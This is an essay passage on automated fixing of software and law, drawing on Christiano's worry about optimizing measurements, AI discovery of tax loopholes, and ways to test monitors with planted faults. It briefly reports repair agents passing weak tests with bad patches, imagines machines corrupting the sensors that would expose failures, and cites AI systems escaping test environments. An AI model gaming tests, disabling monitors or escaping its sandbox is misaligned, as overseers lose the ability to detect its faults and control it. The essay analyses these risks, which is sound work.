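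One reader also found it odd that an intelligent machine would confuse a measurement with the thing it measures. Christiano answered that his machines fully understand the difference, but pursue good measurements because training taught them to. Similarly, people still value love and play after learning that evolution favoured these because they tended to produce descendants.

Christiano was more hopeful about an international agreement to stop, which he said was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. The premise about competition is therefore a prediction about how governments will behave, and they could act differently.

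### Loopholes in the law

Laws are decision rules too, and they are usually much slower to patch than software. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, treats the tax code as a kind of program that takes a year's finances as input and returns the tax owed. Tax lawyers and accountants search it for loopholes, as hackers search software for flaws. He expected AI to join the search and possibly find thousands of loopholes, and he knew of no system of government that could close even hundreds.

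Governments can sometimes patch a tax rule quickly. When a US law capped the property tax deduction starting in 2018, some people tried to pay their 2018 bills in 2017, but the tax authority ruled before 2017 ended that this mostly wouldn't work. Other loopholes last much longer. From about 2000 to 2020, companies used the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to a tax haven. This exploited the way several countries' laws interacted, so no single legislature had made the mistake.

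The most disruptive legal flaws take effect before a court or legislature can respond. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, cite Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that the deputy prime minister held dual citizenship, and the resulting crisis lasted about 18 months.

AI models were bad at finding legal flaws in 2025. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant serious mistakes in real legislation, and the best of six models scored only 10% at finding them. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested models on past tax schemes and found them "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance". Models have improved a great deal since. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes German researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of loopholes in German law that, to their knowledge,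 nobody had recorded. They published only those they thought wouldn't cause serious harm.

The German researchers note that courts neutralize most legal loopholes through interpretation, since a judge can reject a reading that defeats the law's purpose. In 2021, Schneier expected vague wording to protect many laws for a while because AI needed formal rules to work with, and he thought financial rules would be exploited first. Vague wording offers less protection now that models can work directly from legal text, but judges can still reject a clever reading.

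### What automated rule-making would gain and lose

Schneier suggests using the same technology to test a bill before it passes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a prototype that could help, described in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* They translated a selection of laws into formal rules, then had a program try many ways for a company to set up subsidiaries and license its patents among them. They compared only structures that did business in the same countries, so without loopholes each should have kept roughly the same profit after tax. Some kept far more, and the most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that make the Dutch Sandwich possible.

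The researchers already knew about this scheme and chose laws relevant to it. Their test shows that the method can expose a loophole, but finding a new one in a complete tax code would be much harder.

A government could go further and let software write and adopt the patches, closing loopholes in days. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, argues that tax rules written as formally checked programs would behave exactly as specified, unlike the output of a language model. But Lawsky expects formalisation to shift discretion, and doesn't think law could consist entirely of code. For example, a judge can decide what counts as a "reasonable" expense in each case, but somebody has to define the term before a program can apply it.

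Rules that change constantly also burden honest people. A company that builds a factory because of a tax credit needs the credit to still exist when the factory opens. If the rules changed every week, ordinary taxpayers would struggle to keep up, and the exploiters with the best software would have the least trouble.

Public consultation could suffer as well. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the US tax authorities are getting an overwhelming number of comments, many of them written by AI. Officials could ask an AI model to summarise the comments, but then AI would be writing many of the objections as well as the summary that officials rely on. A TalksOnLaw interview with the legal scholar Scott Shapiro raises the related problem of correct legal reasoning that no person can follow. Citizens would have to accept the result on authority,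 which is a poor basis for making them pay a tax.

Christiano's argument applies to such a system. If a tax authority adopted whichever patches most reduced the avoidance it detected, some would succeed by pushing avoidance into places where the authority wasn't looking.

### How far the premises hold in software

Most software fixes respond to detected failures, and automated repair usually starts with a crash, but many serious faults never cause one. A program with a logic bug runs smoothly but breaks a rule its developers took for granted, as when an online shop accepts the same gift card twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to find such bugs with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best. These methods help owners find faults that other tools miss, but also make them more dependent on AI to do so.

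AI models now find flaws, fix them and review the fixes, but detection doesn't yet depend entirely on them. Anyone can still reproduce a crash without AI. Outside experts have checked many of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported, and security companies run decoy servers that record attacks. Attackers are also an independent check, because they profit from a hole whether or not the owner's monitors report it, though careful ones may leave no trace.

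Some developers and companies have slowed down despite competition. PHP's developers spent ten weeks on a fix, Anthropic held back confirmed flaws partly to spare maintainers, and Cloudflare gave up instant worldwide release for most configuration changes. But Cloudflare did so after outages visible to its customers. A company whose updates caused no visible harm would have had less reason to accept the delay. Attackers who can build an exploit in a day also pressure everyone to release quickly.

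Rollback doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices. Christiano's story also includes a period when people could still shut the machines down but chose not to, so a working off switch doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time.

People still decide whether to accept most patches to open-source software, although many approve changes without comment. Nobody reads each new file for Cloudflare's bot detector. People have also begun to judge changes by their results. At the company that doubled its code changes, the main reassurance was that developers didn't undo a larger share of them.

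The last step, in which machines corrupt the sensors, has the least support so far. Repair agents have passed weak tests with bad patches, but that falls well short of disabling the monitors that would expose a failure. Still, the step isn't far-fetched. Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their systems escaped test environments and hacked other computers.

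### How machine checking could improve understanding

People have never understood most software very well. The mistakes in plexus-utils and in Cloudflare's older traffic software went uncorrected for years. If AI had found either earlier, people would have known more about their own systems.

Shapiro (2026) gives an older example in *Posting Through the Singularity*. Faulty device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers, used to crash many computers, so Microsoft began checking drivers with a model checker before release. While an ordinary test runs a program on particular inputs, a model checker searches the possible paths through a simplified version of the program for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it can show the programmer the steps that lead to the failure. Shapiro expects similar machines to find legal loopholes before lawyers do.

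Schneier also expects defenders to win in the long run, because they can search new software and laws for flaws before either is used. He warns that a dangerous transition will come first, while attackers search old code and laws that are hard to patch.

Machine-checked proofs are the best answer to Christiano's worry about judging by results, because they also cover inputs that haven't arrived yet. A small, separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But proofs work only for properties that somebody can state exactly, such as the absence of memory errors, and nobody can state exactly what makes an email unwanted or a tax fair. People could come to know much more about the properties they can state exactly and less about everything else.

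An owner can test whether fewer reports mean fewer faults by having outsiders plant faults and measuring what share the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors report 100 real faults in one year and catch 80% of the planted ones, which suggests about 125 real faults in total. Some years later they report only 20 but catch 10% of the planted ones, which suggests that the total has risen to about 200 even though reports have fallen. This test works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones and the monitors can't tell them apart.
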